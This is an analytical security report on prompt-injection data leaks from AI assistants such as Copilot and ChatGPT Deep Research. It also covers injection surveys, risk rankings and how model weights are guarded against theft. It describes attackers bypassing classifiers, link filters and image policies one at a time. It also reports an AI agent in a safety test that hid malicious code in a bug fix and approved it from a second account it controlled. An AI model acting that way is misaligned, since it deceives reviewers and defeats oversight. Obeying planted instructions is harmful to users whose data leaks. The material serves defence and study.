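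Microsoft gave EchoLeak a score of 9.3, compared with 7.5 in the database. Microsoft's entry, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), records that the flaw needs no user action and that its effects cross from one security domain into another. The SearchLeak advisory records no such crossing, although that attack also sent internal data to an outsider. A company that ranks AI flaws by these scores is relying partly on the scorers' views of where Copilot's boundaries lie.

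### ShadowLeak and a request from the vendor's servers

The problem extends beyond Microsoft. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that browses the web to research a question. If a user connected the agent to Gmail, an attacker could send an email with visually hidden instructions telling the agent to collect sensitive data from the inbox and visit a web address containing that data.

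The agent made this visit from OpenAI's servers, so the request might never appear in the user's browser or in the employer's monitoring software on company computers. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

The table compares the six attacks. In each, the attacker used access that the employee had legitimately given to the assistant.

| Attack | Product | Entry point | Access abused | Exit | User action needed | Fixed | Known victims |
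|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Employee's mail, files and chats | Image address, relayed by Teams | Ordinary question | May 2025 | None |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT Deep Research | Email | Connected Gmail inbox | Web visit from OpenAI's side | Research request | August 2025 | None |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot search | Link to a Microsoft site | Employee's mail and files | Image address, relayed by Bing | One click | By 4 June 2026 | None |
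| ReLeak, code | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Employee's mail, files and chats | Network access from the sandbox | Ordinary question | 17 September 2026 | None |
| ReLeak, files | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Employee's mail, files and chats | Link in a saved file | Ordinary question | 11 November 2026 | None |
| ReLeak, images | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Employee's mail, files and chats | Image address, relayed by Bing | Ordinary question | 15 November 2026 | None |

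### Closing one exit at a time

In the Copilot cases, researchers find a way to extract data, Microsoft blocks it, and researchers find another, because the model still follows instructions in text from strangers. New features add more ways for data to leak. An assistant that can display images has one possible route, and one that can also write files and run code has at least three.

Vendors can reasonably reply that they secure all complex software this way. Browser makers have never eliminated memory flaws, but they added barriers and repaired the ones that failed until exploiting a browser became slow and expensive. Ravia makes a related comparison with stack canaries, values that a program places in memory to detect one kind of overflow. They leave the programming mistake in place but usually prevent an attacker from exploiting it. EchoLeak gives the vendors' reply some support. Without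 the Teams service, the researchers would have had only the SharePoint version, which requires the victim to accept a stranger's invitation. Blocking the routes by which data can leave is also quicker than redesigning a language model, and customers benefit without installing anything.

Layered controls add less protection than multiplying their miss rates suggests. Suppose an assistant has four controls and each misses one attempt in ten at random. An attacker with a single try against all four has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. But an attacker with a private copy of the product can work on one control at a time, keeping whatever gets past it before moving on to the next. That takes about ten attempts per control, or about 40 in total. Aim's researchers worked in much the same way, getting past first the classifier, then the link filter, then the image policy. If the vendor then blocks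 the route the data left by, the attacker can reuse the earlier bypasses and only has to replace the last one.

It would therefore be better to restrict data exits as a group. Once Copilot has read an email from outside the company, the software around it could block external images, network access for code and the saving of files with active links until the conversation ends. This is close to Dongol's fence and has the same drawback, because employees would lose those functions whenever a search returned an outside email. The restrictions also have to cover more than the assistant's own tool calls. In the file attack, the data left later, when a background process opened the document, so a monitor limited to the conversation would have recorded only that Copilot saved an ordinary file.

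Companies that use these products can't make most of these changes themselves. They can limit what Copilot reads by restricting what each employee's account can read, because Copilot's access depends on the employee's permissions. They can also keep external email out of the assistant's searches where the product allows it, but this would make the assistant much less useful to a purchasing department that needs answers from suppliers.

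### Successes without a count of failures

Case reports are strong evidence that an attack was possible in a real product with its normal defences on, which few laboratory experiments can show. But as with the Cathedral intrusion, the success rate is unknown, because researchers publish the emails that worked without saying how many they tried.

The cases don't show that Copilot is less secure than its competitors. According to Reddy and Gujral, more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024, so researchers have good reason to study it first, and finding a flaw in it brings them more attention. A product with no published flaws may have been studied less.

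Published case studies also cover only some of the known flaws. On 7 May 2026, Microsoft released an advisory for CVE-2026-26129 under the same title as the one for SearchLeak. Another Microsoft advisory, for CVE-2026-24301, describes an information leak in Microsoft Copilot. Such advisories help establish that a flaw existed and that customers have nothing to install, but a security team can't learn from their one-sentence descriptions which control failed or whether its other assistants have the same weakness.

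No victims are known, which is encouraging, but outsiders cannot easily check whether there were any. In EchoLeak, the employee's browser contacted only a Microsoft service, and in ShadowLeak, the employer's computers might have recorded nothing. The vendors are best placed to look for earlier attacks because the requests passed through their servers, but they also have an interest in finding none, and customers have no comparable records to search.

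## Attacks observed in the wild, incident counts and surveys

Outsiders can search the public web for planted instructions, but they cannot search Microsoft's or OpenAI's servers for signs of stolen data. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, examined 1.2 billion web pages from October 2025 and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 of them, or about one page in 124,000. The affected pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (site addresses) in the sample.

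### Who plants instructions on the web

The researchers found the pages by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases, such as variations on telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions. More than half of the 27,860 matches were harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same words. The researchers found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two search services for internet-connected servers. They searched these services only for the phrases, so the extra cases help show what people write but not how often.

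The table covers all 15,387 injections. Some had more than one aim.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Prevent reuse of personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Make an AI visitor reveal itself | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
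| Extract secrets or the system prompt | 13 | 10 |

Very little of this text is an attempt at theft. Site operators planted about 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl sample, often to confuse or turn away programs that copy their pages. But a company's research agent would read the same text, and an instruction to output random numbers could spoil its work. Only 220 injections came from users of a site, for example in comments. Graf and colleagues considered this route for poisoning training data. The 157 injections with destructive commands, such as deleting a database, may be the most dangerous.

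The counts also overstate how many people are involved. 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. One of them, an instruction to repeat a fixed string indefinitely, appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of those in the collection. Identical text on so many servers suggests shared software or a copied configuration.

### The 32% rise that Google reported

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in several Common Crawl snapshots, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. Google searched for common injection phrases, used its Gemini model to check whether the text was out of place, and had people review the results. The number of injections it classified as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

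Google did not publish the counts behind this percentage. A rise from 25 cases to 33 and a rise from 25,000 to 33,000 are both 32%, but the smaller one could easily be chance. Even a large rise might come from a single operator, since one site in Khodayari and colleagues' data repeated the same instruction on 540 pages.

Khodayari and colleagues also looked up older copies of the pages in their sample. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time. Planted text therefore tends to stay up for a long time, but this result can't confirm that it is spreading, because the sample leaves out pages whose owners had removed an injection before October 2025.

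Most of what Google found was unsophisticated, including pranks that changed an assistant's tone, notes on how to summarise a page, and advertisements for businesses. One site tried to lure AI agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, but mostly from people who seemed to be experimenting or joking. It saw no significant use of the data theft methods that researchers published in 2025.

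Both searches miss the same kinds of injections. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, keyword searches miss disguised wording, and a site can show an injection only to AI agents. These methods would not have found the EchoLeak email, which went to a private mailbox and never mentioned AI.

### Planted text and attacks that worked

Planted text does harm only if an AI system reads and follows it. To see how often that happens, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different injections from their collection and had 13 models summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, for 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%.

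Models followed 3.9% of injections when they received the page as plain text, 1.1% when they received its HTML code or a structured snapshot, and 0.2% when they received the server's complete response. Many site owners hide injections with tiny or nearly invisible lettering. HTML preserves this formatting, but in plain text the hidden sentence looks like any other. The low rates for the longer formats are partly misleading, because many of those runs failed when the page was too long for the model. The plain-text rate may also be too low, because converting a page to plain text normally removes the headers and comments that contain many injections, so the model never receives them.

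Small open models were the most vulnerable, following 8% of injections in plain text. Closed commercial models followed 0.6% of injections across all formats. In six runs, a model warned about the injection and followed it anyway, so a warning in the output doesn't prove that the attack failed.

The experiment shows that ordinary text from the web sometimes works as an attack, even without the adaptation that made laboratory attacks so effective. These models could only write summaries, so the experiment doesn't show how often planted text would make an agent send a file or a payment.

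Security vendors have described more deliberate attempts. AI Productivity's *Palo Alto Networks Finds Prompt Injection Attacks Actively Weaponized Across the Web* reports that Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found a site in December 2025 that combined 24 injection techniques to get past an AI system that screens advertisements. The attacker had a commercial motive. The text on the page can't show whether the system approved the advertisement.

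Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint, like Google, found both harmless and malicious injections. The malicious ones the two companies found included attempts to obtain API keys, the credentials that programs use to access online services. These findings indicate that people attempt prompt injection outside laboratories, but they do not show how often it succeeds.

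### Attempts to influence AI search and training data

The web searches also found attempts at something close to data poisoning. Of the 1,521 promotional injections in Khodayari and colleagues' collection, 1,040 promoted a product or other content, 542 told AI systems to cite the page, and 502 told them to give positive reviews. Another 48 recommended a job candidate to AI screening software. On one site, 540 pages carried an instruction for models to treat the page as the authoritative source on its subject and distrust all others.

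Google found a more elaborate promotional injection that seemed to come from an automated search engine optimisation tool. If such tools now add injections by default, site owners may be planting them without knowing much about AI.

Neither study checked whether the text changed any AI search product's answers. The text was mainly aimed at systems that read the page at run time. It could also reach training data, because developers often start from Common Crawl. But they usually remove near-duplicate pages, which would eliminate most of the 540 copies. An instruction to cite a page is also very different from the carefully written documents Hu and colleagues used to plant a backdoor.

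IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* found that 15% of organisations with a security incident involving their AI models or applications, about 12 organisations, attributed it to data poisoning. IBM collected no information that would identify them, so outsiders can't check what the attackers planted or how the companies traced the damage to it. Tracing it would be difficult because a company normally sees the wrong answer but not the document that caused it.

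### How OWASP ranked the risks

In August 2026, OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a widely used list of security risks. Earlier editions relied on the judgement of practitioners. This time, the project also compared their votes with records of actual incidents. ReversingLabs, a security company that interviewed the project's co-chair Steve Wilson, describes the method:

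1. The project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI.
2. Automated classifiers read the records and found 6,639 with enough detail to sort by type of risk.
3. The final ranking gave the votes a weight of 75% and the incidents a weight of 25%.

The project's leaders gave the votes more weight so that one unusual year of incidents could not outweigh the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. The table combines accounts from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

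| Risk | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Votes compared with incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top 10 on incidents alone |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency (too many tools, permissions or too much autonomy) | 6 | 3 | Close agreement |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top on incidents |

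The weights alone don't explain why prompt injection stayed first. If OWASP had simply averaged the two rankings, prompt injection would have scored at least

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

where a lower score is better. Sensitive information disclosure would have scored 2 if both sources ranked it second, and would have taken first place. OWASP therefore presumably took into account how strongly people voted as well as the order, which makes the result depend on how it converted votes and incidents to a common scale.

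OWASP attributes the low number of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect": companies work hard to stop these attacks, so few successful ones reach a public database. This is plausible, but the count can't confirm it, because supporters could take a high count as evidence of danger and a low count as evidence of good defences. A better test would compare companies that defend against prompt injection with companies that don't, or count the attempts that defences block.

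Classification may explain part of the gap. A single attack can have prompt injection as its cause, excessive agency as the condition that made it possible, and information disclosure as its result. Microsoft's advisory for SearchLeak has "Information Disclosure" in its title, so a classifier could reasonably count that flaw under disclosure rather than prompt injection. Vulnerability databases also record flaws rather than victims, so EchoLeak would count once whether attackers had used it against no companies or a thousand.

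Victims of misinformation can often see it. Someone who receives a false answer from a chatbot can publish a screenshot, while an employee whose assistant leaks a file may never find out. The incident record therefore reflects which failures become public as much as which are common.

The votes are also biased, because many practitioners work for companies that sell AI security products, and some of those companies fund the project. In a press release, OWASP (2026) quotes a new sponsor, WitnessAI, as well as Michael Bargury of Zenity, who says that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency. That conclusion suits the interests of a security vendor. Still, both the votes and the incidents support excessive agency's rise to third place, which makes it easier to defend than prompt injection's first place.

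### IBM's surveys of companies with breaches

IBM (2026) studied 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026, and found that more than 20% of them had a breach that targeted their AI models or applications. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* gives the figure as 21%, up from 13% a year earlier. The share among all companies would be lower, because the study included only organisations that had been breached. If 10% of companies have a data breach in a year, 21% of those would be about 2% of all companies.

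The study doesn't use a random sample of breaches either. For the 2025 edition, researchers recruited 600 organisations and carried out 3,470 interviews with people who knew about the breach, including executives, finance managers and IT staff. They left out very small and very large breaches. Organisations that agree to discuss a breach may also keep better records or have less to hide than those that refuse.

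The answers depend on what respondents count as a security incident. One 2025 question was "Has your organization experienced a security incident involving shadow AI?", meaning AI tools that employees use without the company's approval. Twenty per cent answered yes and 11% were unsure. By 2026, the share reporting such incidents had reached 43%. Respondents have to decide whether an employee who pastes a customer list into a chatbot has caused a security incident, and publicity about AI could change that decision from one year to the next.

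Better awareness could also explain some of the increase in breaches of AI models and applications. In 2025, 8% of organisations were unsure whether their breach involved an AI security incident. If all of those breaches had involved one, the 2025 figure would have been 21%. Companies also used more AI in 2026, so breaches could have risen even if the risk to each system stayed the same.

IBM's figure on access controls has attracted the most attention. In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge*, 92% of organisations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls for AI, compared with 97% in 2025. This figure means little without knowing how many other organisations lacked them. IBM also reports that 40% of organisations use access controls on AI models and data. If both figures cover the same 602 organisations and mean the same thing by access controls, they imply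 roughly the following:

| | Organisations | AI breaches | Share with an AI breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI access controls | 241 | 10 | 4% |
| Without AI access controls | 361 | 116 | 32% |

Hindsight probably accounts for some of the eightfold difference, because few people would describe their controls as proper after an intruder got past them. Organisations with good access controls are also likely to have better security in general. IBM, which sponsors the study, sells data security products and advertises them on the same page. There are good reasons to restrict access to AI systems, but this survey can't show how many breaches that would prevent.

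The survey is even less reliable on types of attack. In 2025, 17% of organisations with an AI incident (about 13 organisations) named prompt injection, and 24% named model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers. The second figure is surprisingly high for such a technical attack, and some respondents may have used the term for any leak of data through a model. IBM (2025) acknowledged that organisations with AI-related breaches were a small part of its sample.

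In 2026, the two most common causes of AI breaches were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins, and badly configured cloud services, at 27% each. Attackers can exploit these weaknesses without manipulating a model. Prompt injection incidents cost an average of $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. If prompt injection made up the same share of AI incidents as in 2025, the $5.89 million average comes from only about 21 organisations, and a few expensive cases could explain the difference.

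In the survey, attacks that use AI against ordinary targets are more common than attacks on AI systems. IBM reports that one in four malicious breaches in 2026 was AI-enabled, a 56% increase. According to Baker Donelson, deepfake impersonation made up 45% of these attacks, and AI-enabled malware and AI-generated phishing made up 19% each. The increase may compare two different groups, because the 2025 figure was 16% of all breaches, not just malicious ones. Victims also often have to guess whether an attacker used AI, because a phishing email written by AI can look exactly like one written by a person.

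### Rare attacks or unnoticed ones

The number of prompt injection incidents in a public database is roughly

attempts × P(success) × P(noticed) × P(disclosed) × P(labelled as prompt injection)

with each probability depending on the steps before it. Very different situations can produce the same count, as these invented numbers show.

| | If attacks are rare | If attacks go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
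| Attempts | 200 | 10,000 |
| Successful | 2 | 100 |
| Noticed by the company | 1 | 10 |
| Disclosed | 1 | 2 |
| Labelled as prompt injection | 1 | 1 |

Both columns end with one recorded incident, but one of them includes 98 more successful attacks.

Two teams searched billions of web pages and found few attempts at theft, none of which looked advanced, which supports the view that attacks are rare. Criminals also have easier options, such as stealing a password or exploiting a badly configured cloud service. Google suggests that attackers used to find indirect prompt injection difficult and unreliable, because AI systems often failed to carry out harmful actions even after an attack had fooled them. It expects more attacks as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

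Companies probably also miss attacks. As with EchoLeak, a successful injection may leave nothing unusual in the company's logs. Even among conventional breaches, companies' own security teams and tools detected only half in IBM's 2025 study, and outsiders or the attackers themselves revealed the rest. A company is even less likely to notice an attack on a tool it doesn't know its employees use. If it does discover an attack, it may have to report the loss of personal data, but it can often keep the method secret.

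Attacks in public web pages are probably rare, because researchers have looked at a very large number of pages and found few. Nobody has published a similar count for email, shared files or chat messages, which matter more for a workplace assistant. The lack of recorded attacks there is weak evidence that few have happened.

AI vendors could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how many injections they block and how many they later find had succeeded. A company could also check for itself by placing a fake password in a mailbox that the assistant reads and setting an alarm for any attempt to use it. An alarm would not prove prompt injection, since someone might have broken into the mailbox directly. But if the company also records which emails and files the assistant read before each tool call, it has a good chance of identifying the cause.

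## Model weights: who can reach them and how well they are guarded

There are even fewer public records of stolen model weights than of prompt injection. RAND (2024) counts at least one permanent leak of a leading model, and arguably a second. These are too few cases to estimate a theft rate, so most of what outsiders know about how well weights are protected comes from experts' judgement and AI developers' own descriptions.

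### A copied file keeps working

A company can't disable a stolen weight file the way it can a stolen password, which stops working once the company changes it. The file keeps working even if the company deletes the original or trains a better model, and the thief can sell or publish it.

The thief also avoids nearly all of the cost. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model requires computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024. It also requires knowledge of the architecture, the way the model's layers fit together, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

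Many of a developer's safeguards run outside the weights file. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, notes that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 runs behind additional classifiers that block dangerous requests, while Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to invited organisations. Anyone who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5, and could run it without classifiers, logs or an account that Anthropic could suspend. The model might still refuse some requests because of its training, but the thief could remove those refusals by fine-tuning.

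Stolen access is much easier to recover from than stolen weights, as an incident from April 2026 shows. Contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an API key for several Anthropic models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Because the contractors never had the weights, losing the key ended their access to the model.

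### What a company has to lose

Frontier developers train the most advanced models. If a model's weights are stolen, its developer could lose the product of its whole investment, and other people could be harmed if the model has dangerous abilities. RAND wrote its framework for these developers. The framework excludes models that a developer has published, because guarding one copy of a file is pointless when anyone can download it.

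If a company fine-tunes a published model on its own records, a thief who steals the weights gains only what the fine-tuning added. That may include customer names or contract terms that the model memorised, and the thief can query the model without limit to try to extract them. The company should protect the weights about as carefully as the records it trained on. It should also look for forgotten copies on laptops, in backups and in old cloud folders, since RAND lists less secure copies as one route to theft.

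A company that rents a model over the internet has no weight file to guard, even if it pays the provider to fine-tune the model. It still has to protect the keys and credentials that its assistant uses. *AI Security Policy* (ekr, 2026) points out that it also has to trust the provider with its data and rely on the provider to return proper answers. Running a model locally is somewhat safer in this respect, although a model from an untrusted developer may still behave maliciously. If someone stole the weights from the provider, the customer would be affected indirectly, because the thief could practise prompt injections on the exact model behind the customer's assistant without the provider seeing the attempts.

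### How RAND grades attackers and defences

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six government information security specialists and 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. It then compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. The list includes familiar techniques such as guessing passwords and exploiting outdated software. It also includes bribery, placing a spy among job candidates, picking up signals that leak from equipment, and armed break-ins.

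RAND included an attack vector only if there was evidence of real use, several experts testified that someone had used it secretly, or most of the experts who commented considered it new but likely. RAND had already sorted attackers into five classes, each of which can do everything the class below can. It defined one security level (SL) to withstand each class.

| Level | Scale of the attack it should withstand | Typical attacker |
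|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 | Amateur |
| SL2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Crime syndicate, or an insider |
| SL4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Leading state agency, in a routine operation |
| SL5 | 1,000 leading experts, several years, up to $1 billion | One of the most capable states, in a top-priority operation |

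The experts scored how feasible each attack vector is for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). These scores largely determine which defences a level needs. For an attack vector *v*, the defences start at

level(*v*) = the smallest *k* for which score(*v*, class *k*) > 1

If secretly tapping a cable scores 1 for feasibility for the first three classes of attacker and 3 for the fourth, a company needs to defend against it to reach SL4 but not SL3. Eight of the 38 attack vectors follow this pattern, with low feasibility for the first three classes but not for states.

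The scores are less precise than the formula makes them look. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, and RAND describes each score as a "center of mass" of opinion, not an average. Each score also applies to a single operation against an ordinary technology company with only basic security. A developer therefore can't convert its security level into a probability of theft.

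The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and the three weaker classes, but much less about what states can do. The framework is therefore least certain at SL4 and SL5, the levels that matter most for frontier models. RAND has good reasons to think its scores may be too low. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Estimating what an attack costs is also misleading, because a state that has already built a tool can reuse it at little extra cost.

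The scores also describe what was feasible in 2024. Anthropic warns in its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) that AI lets attackers work faster and across more targets with fewer resources. If so, ten people with a million dollars can now do more than RAND's experts assumed, and defences that met SL3 in 2024 may no longer withstand the attackers that level was designed for.

### Keeping people and programs away from the file

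Model weights are easier to protect than most secrets because hardly any of the researchers and customers who run a model need the file itself. Engineers can therefore keep the weights on a small number of monitored servers and delete other copies.

A hardened interface makes use of this difference. It is a narrow program that accepts a prompt and returns an answer, with no command for returning the weights. If a researcher needs more, such as the model's internal activity for a certain prompt, engineers can add a separate function with its own limits. Each added function makes the interface more convenient but less secure, because it gives an attacker another piece of software to exploit.

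In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights. Suppose an attacker has tricked an employee into running a malicious program and hopes to copy a model:

1. The employee's computer runs only approved software, so it should block the program.
2. If the attacker gets a password instead, logging in also requires a physical security key, which won't respond to a fake login page.
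3. If the attacker steals the employee's active session, sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved devices and network locations. Privileged cloud sessions also expire after an hour.
4. If the attacker works from inside the employee's own computer, a second employee still has to approve access to the weights.
5. If the attacker gets that approval, the network limits how fast data can leave, and cloud rules prevent anyone from saving the weights in outside storage.

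The other controls separate more sensitive networks from less sensitive ones and search the combined logs for unusual activity. According to the commentary on the August report, Anthropic again listed ten controls but redacted its caveats on six of them, so outsiders can't tell which controls have known gaps.

Two-person approval is a strong control against a single stolen account or dishonest employee, but it has the same weakness as human approval of an agent's actions. According to the February report, staff who review commands written by Anthropic's coding agent often miss malicious ones even when the disguise is simple, probably because almost nothing they review is malicious. Someone who approves access to weights every day could become careless in the same way.

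The two accounts also have to belong to two different people. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested AI agents with internet access and without their normal safeguards. One agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project inside a genuine bug fix, then used a second account it controlled to approve the change. A company that verifies its staff in person is harder to fool, but an attacker who takes over two employees' computers could still approve their own change.

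Ordinary encryption protects model weights on a disk or in transit, but a processor has to decrypt them to run the model, and an administrator of the machine could copy them then. Confidential computing reduces this risk. The processor keeps the memory it uses encrypted and produces a signed statement of which software it is running. A separate key server checks the statement and releases the decryption key only if the software is on an approved list. This is especially useful to a developer that runs its model in someone else's data centre. It doesn't help if the approved software has a flaw that leaks the weights, and a well-equipped attacker may be able to attack the chip itself.

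### Thirteen minutes or ninety-three days

The size of a frontier model makes it slow to steal, provided that the network is slow too. The time needed to copy a file is

time = size in bits ÷ transfer rate

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying it takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, a normal speed inside a data centre, and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second. The table also includes a much smaller model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each.

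| Outgoing speed | 1-terabyte model | 16-gigabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 13 seconds |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 2 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 21 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 36 hours |

A limit of 1 megabit a second can be practical even for a busy text service, because text takes up very little space. At about four bytes per token, the limit allows around 31,000 tokens a second, enough to answer 1,000 people at once at a comfortable reading speed. Images and video would need far more bandwidth.

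An attacker can cut the 93 days to 23 by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes the model slightly worse. If 100 servers each hold a copy and may each send 1 megabit a second, an attacker who controls them all can take a different part from each and copy even the 16-bit weights in 22 hours. The limit therefore has to apply to the total data leaving the site, which is difficult for a developer with millions of customers. A limit on outgoing data also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

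The 93-day delay is also useless unless someone notices the copying in that time, and RAND reports that most advanced intruders remain undiscovered for years. A slow connection therefore needs an alarm, such as one that compares the amount of data leaving each server with the length of the answers it has produced.

These limits do little to protect a company with a fine-tuned 8-billion-weight model. At 1 megabit a second, a thief who starts on Friday evening can copy the whole file by Sunday morning. Many companies store only the changes made by fine-tuning, and that file can be far smaller. Such a company has to rely on restricting who can read the file.

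### What level 5 would cost

SL5 is a goal that no AI company has reached yet. A draft standard appeared in 2026 to help developers plan for it. Protection at this level has to cover machines, networks, buildings, staff and suppliers together, because an attacker with a billion dollars will look for the weakest of them. The weights would sit on isolated networks, with hardware that physically limits what data can leave.

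Today researchers can start an experiment from a laptop, install a new software library and discuss the result with colleagues elsewhere. On an isolated network, someone has to inspect each library before it comes in, and researchers may have to go to a particular building to use the model.

In the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) expect that protecting the methods and know-how behind AI models at the top two security levels will require shielded facilities divided into compartments, background checks to government standards, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Some of this may be impossible without government help. They think security probably conflicts more sharply with productivity for ideas than for weights, since an idea can leak in a conversation. Protecting weights alone should therefore be less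 burdensome than this list implies.

A developer may also need to protect the methods it uses to build its models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A competitor who learned the methods would still need chips and data but could catch up much more cheaply. The researchers allow for different security levels for weights and methods, for example level 4 for weights and level 2 for methods, if a developer thinks attackers are more interested in the weights.

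Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend planning secure buildings and staff vetting early because both take years to arrange. The objection is that a developer that slows its research could fall behind less careful competitors, whose models would then be the ones worth stealing. This supports setting common requirements for all developers more than it supports leaving weights exposed.

### The December 2026 reviews

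On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic disputed the account of the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report.

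Anthropic's objection matters for the exact rating because an outside reviewer can't see whether approvals really need two people or whether old copies of a model remain on a forgotten server. The reviewer could therefore rate a company too low by missing a control, or too high by missing a flaw.

The objection matters much less for the question of whether Anthropic could keep out a determined state, because the company agrees that it could not. In the February report, Anthropic lists the attackers that its protections for advanced models leave out of scope:

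- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, for example with new attack techniques or by recruiting insiders
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, which can develop new attacks using flaws unknown to the software's makers
- sophisticated insiders

The August report excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers with such techniques. According to both Faisal and the commentary, it added that no frontier developer currently meets the standard of protecting against them.

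In the February report, a "sophisticated insider" is any insider who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access, not only a trained spy. This includes the people the two-person rule is meant to control. RAND's third class of attacker includes disgruntled employees, so a developer that makes no strong claim about insiders with access may well fall short of SL3. Anthropic's own description is therefore compatible with the disputed rating.

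Brianna Rosen, formerly of the White House's National Security Council, has studied how OpenAI and Anthropic protect themselves and told the Financial Times that neither is fully at SL3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that Rosen proposed isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access, all of which could slow development. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments with the companies. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs could do a lot more and should be required to. RAND consulted Neuberger for its 2024 framework, so these judgements are not completely independent.

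The companies are at least taking espionage seriously. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. This hiring doesn't show that the weights are safe, and neither does the fact that the Cathedral intrusion reached business systems but no weights.

Anthropic expects model weights to become harder to protect. According to the commentary, the August report gives three reasons. New computing sites, run by providers with uneven security, give attackers more places to attack. AI models improve faster than defences. And as developers close the other ways of getting a model's abilities without its safeguards, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

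A company that rents a model should assume in its planning that a capable state could obtain the weights. If the company keeps its data in separate systems with their own access controls, having the weights won't by itself let an attacker read that data.

### Model files from outside

Companies that download models also risk running malicious code hidden in the files. A weight file should contain only numbers, but some formats can also contain instructions. Python's pickle format, long a common way to save models, stores steps for rebuilding the saved objects. One of those steps can be a command that runs as soon as someone loads the file. This gives the attacker the same access as the person or server loading it.

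The safetensors format avoids this by storing only the numbers and a short description of their layout. Some downloaded models still include program files, which the loading software runs if the user allows it. A company can require safetensors, refuse such programs unless someone has reviewed them, and open new models on an isolated machine without credentials.

An attacker can also replace a genuine model with an altered one. A cryptographic hash detects this if the company gets the correct hash from somewhere the attacker can't change. If the hash is on the same page as the file, an attacker who controls the page can replace both. A digital signature solves this problem:

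1. The publisher computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key that never leaves the publisher.
2. The company obtains the matching public key separately, ideally well before the download.
3. It computes the hash of the downloaded file and checks the signature against it. An attacker without the private key can't produce a valid signature for an altered file.

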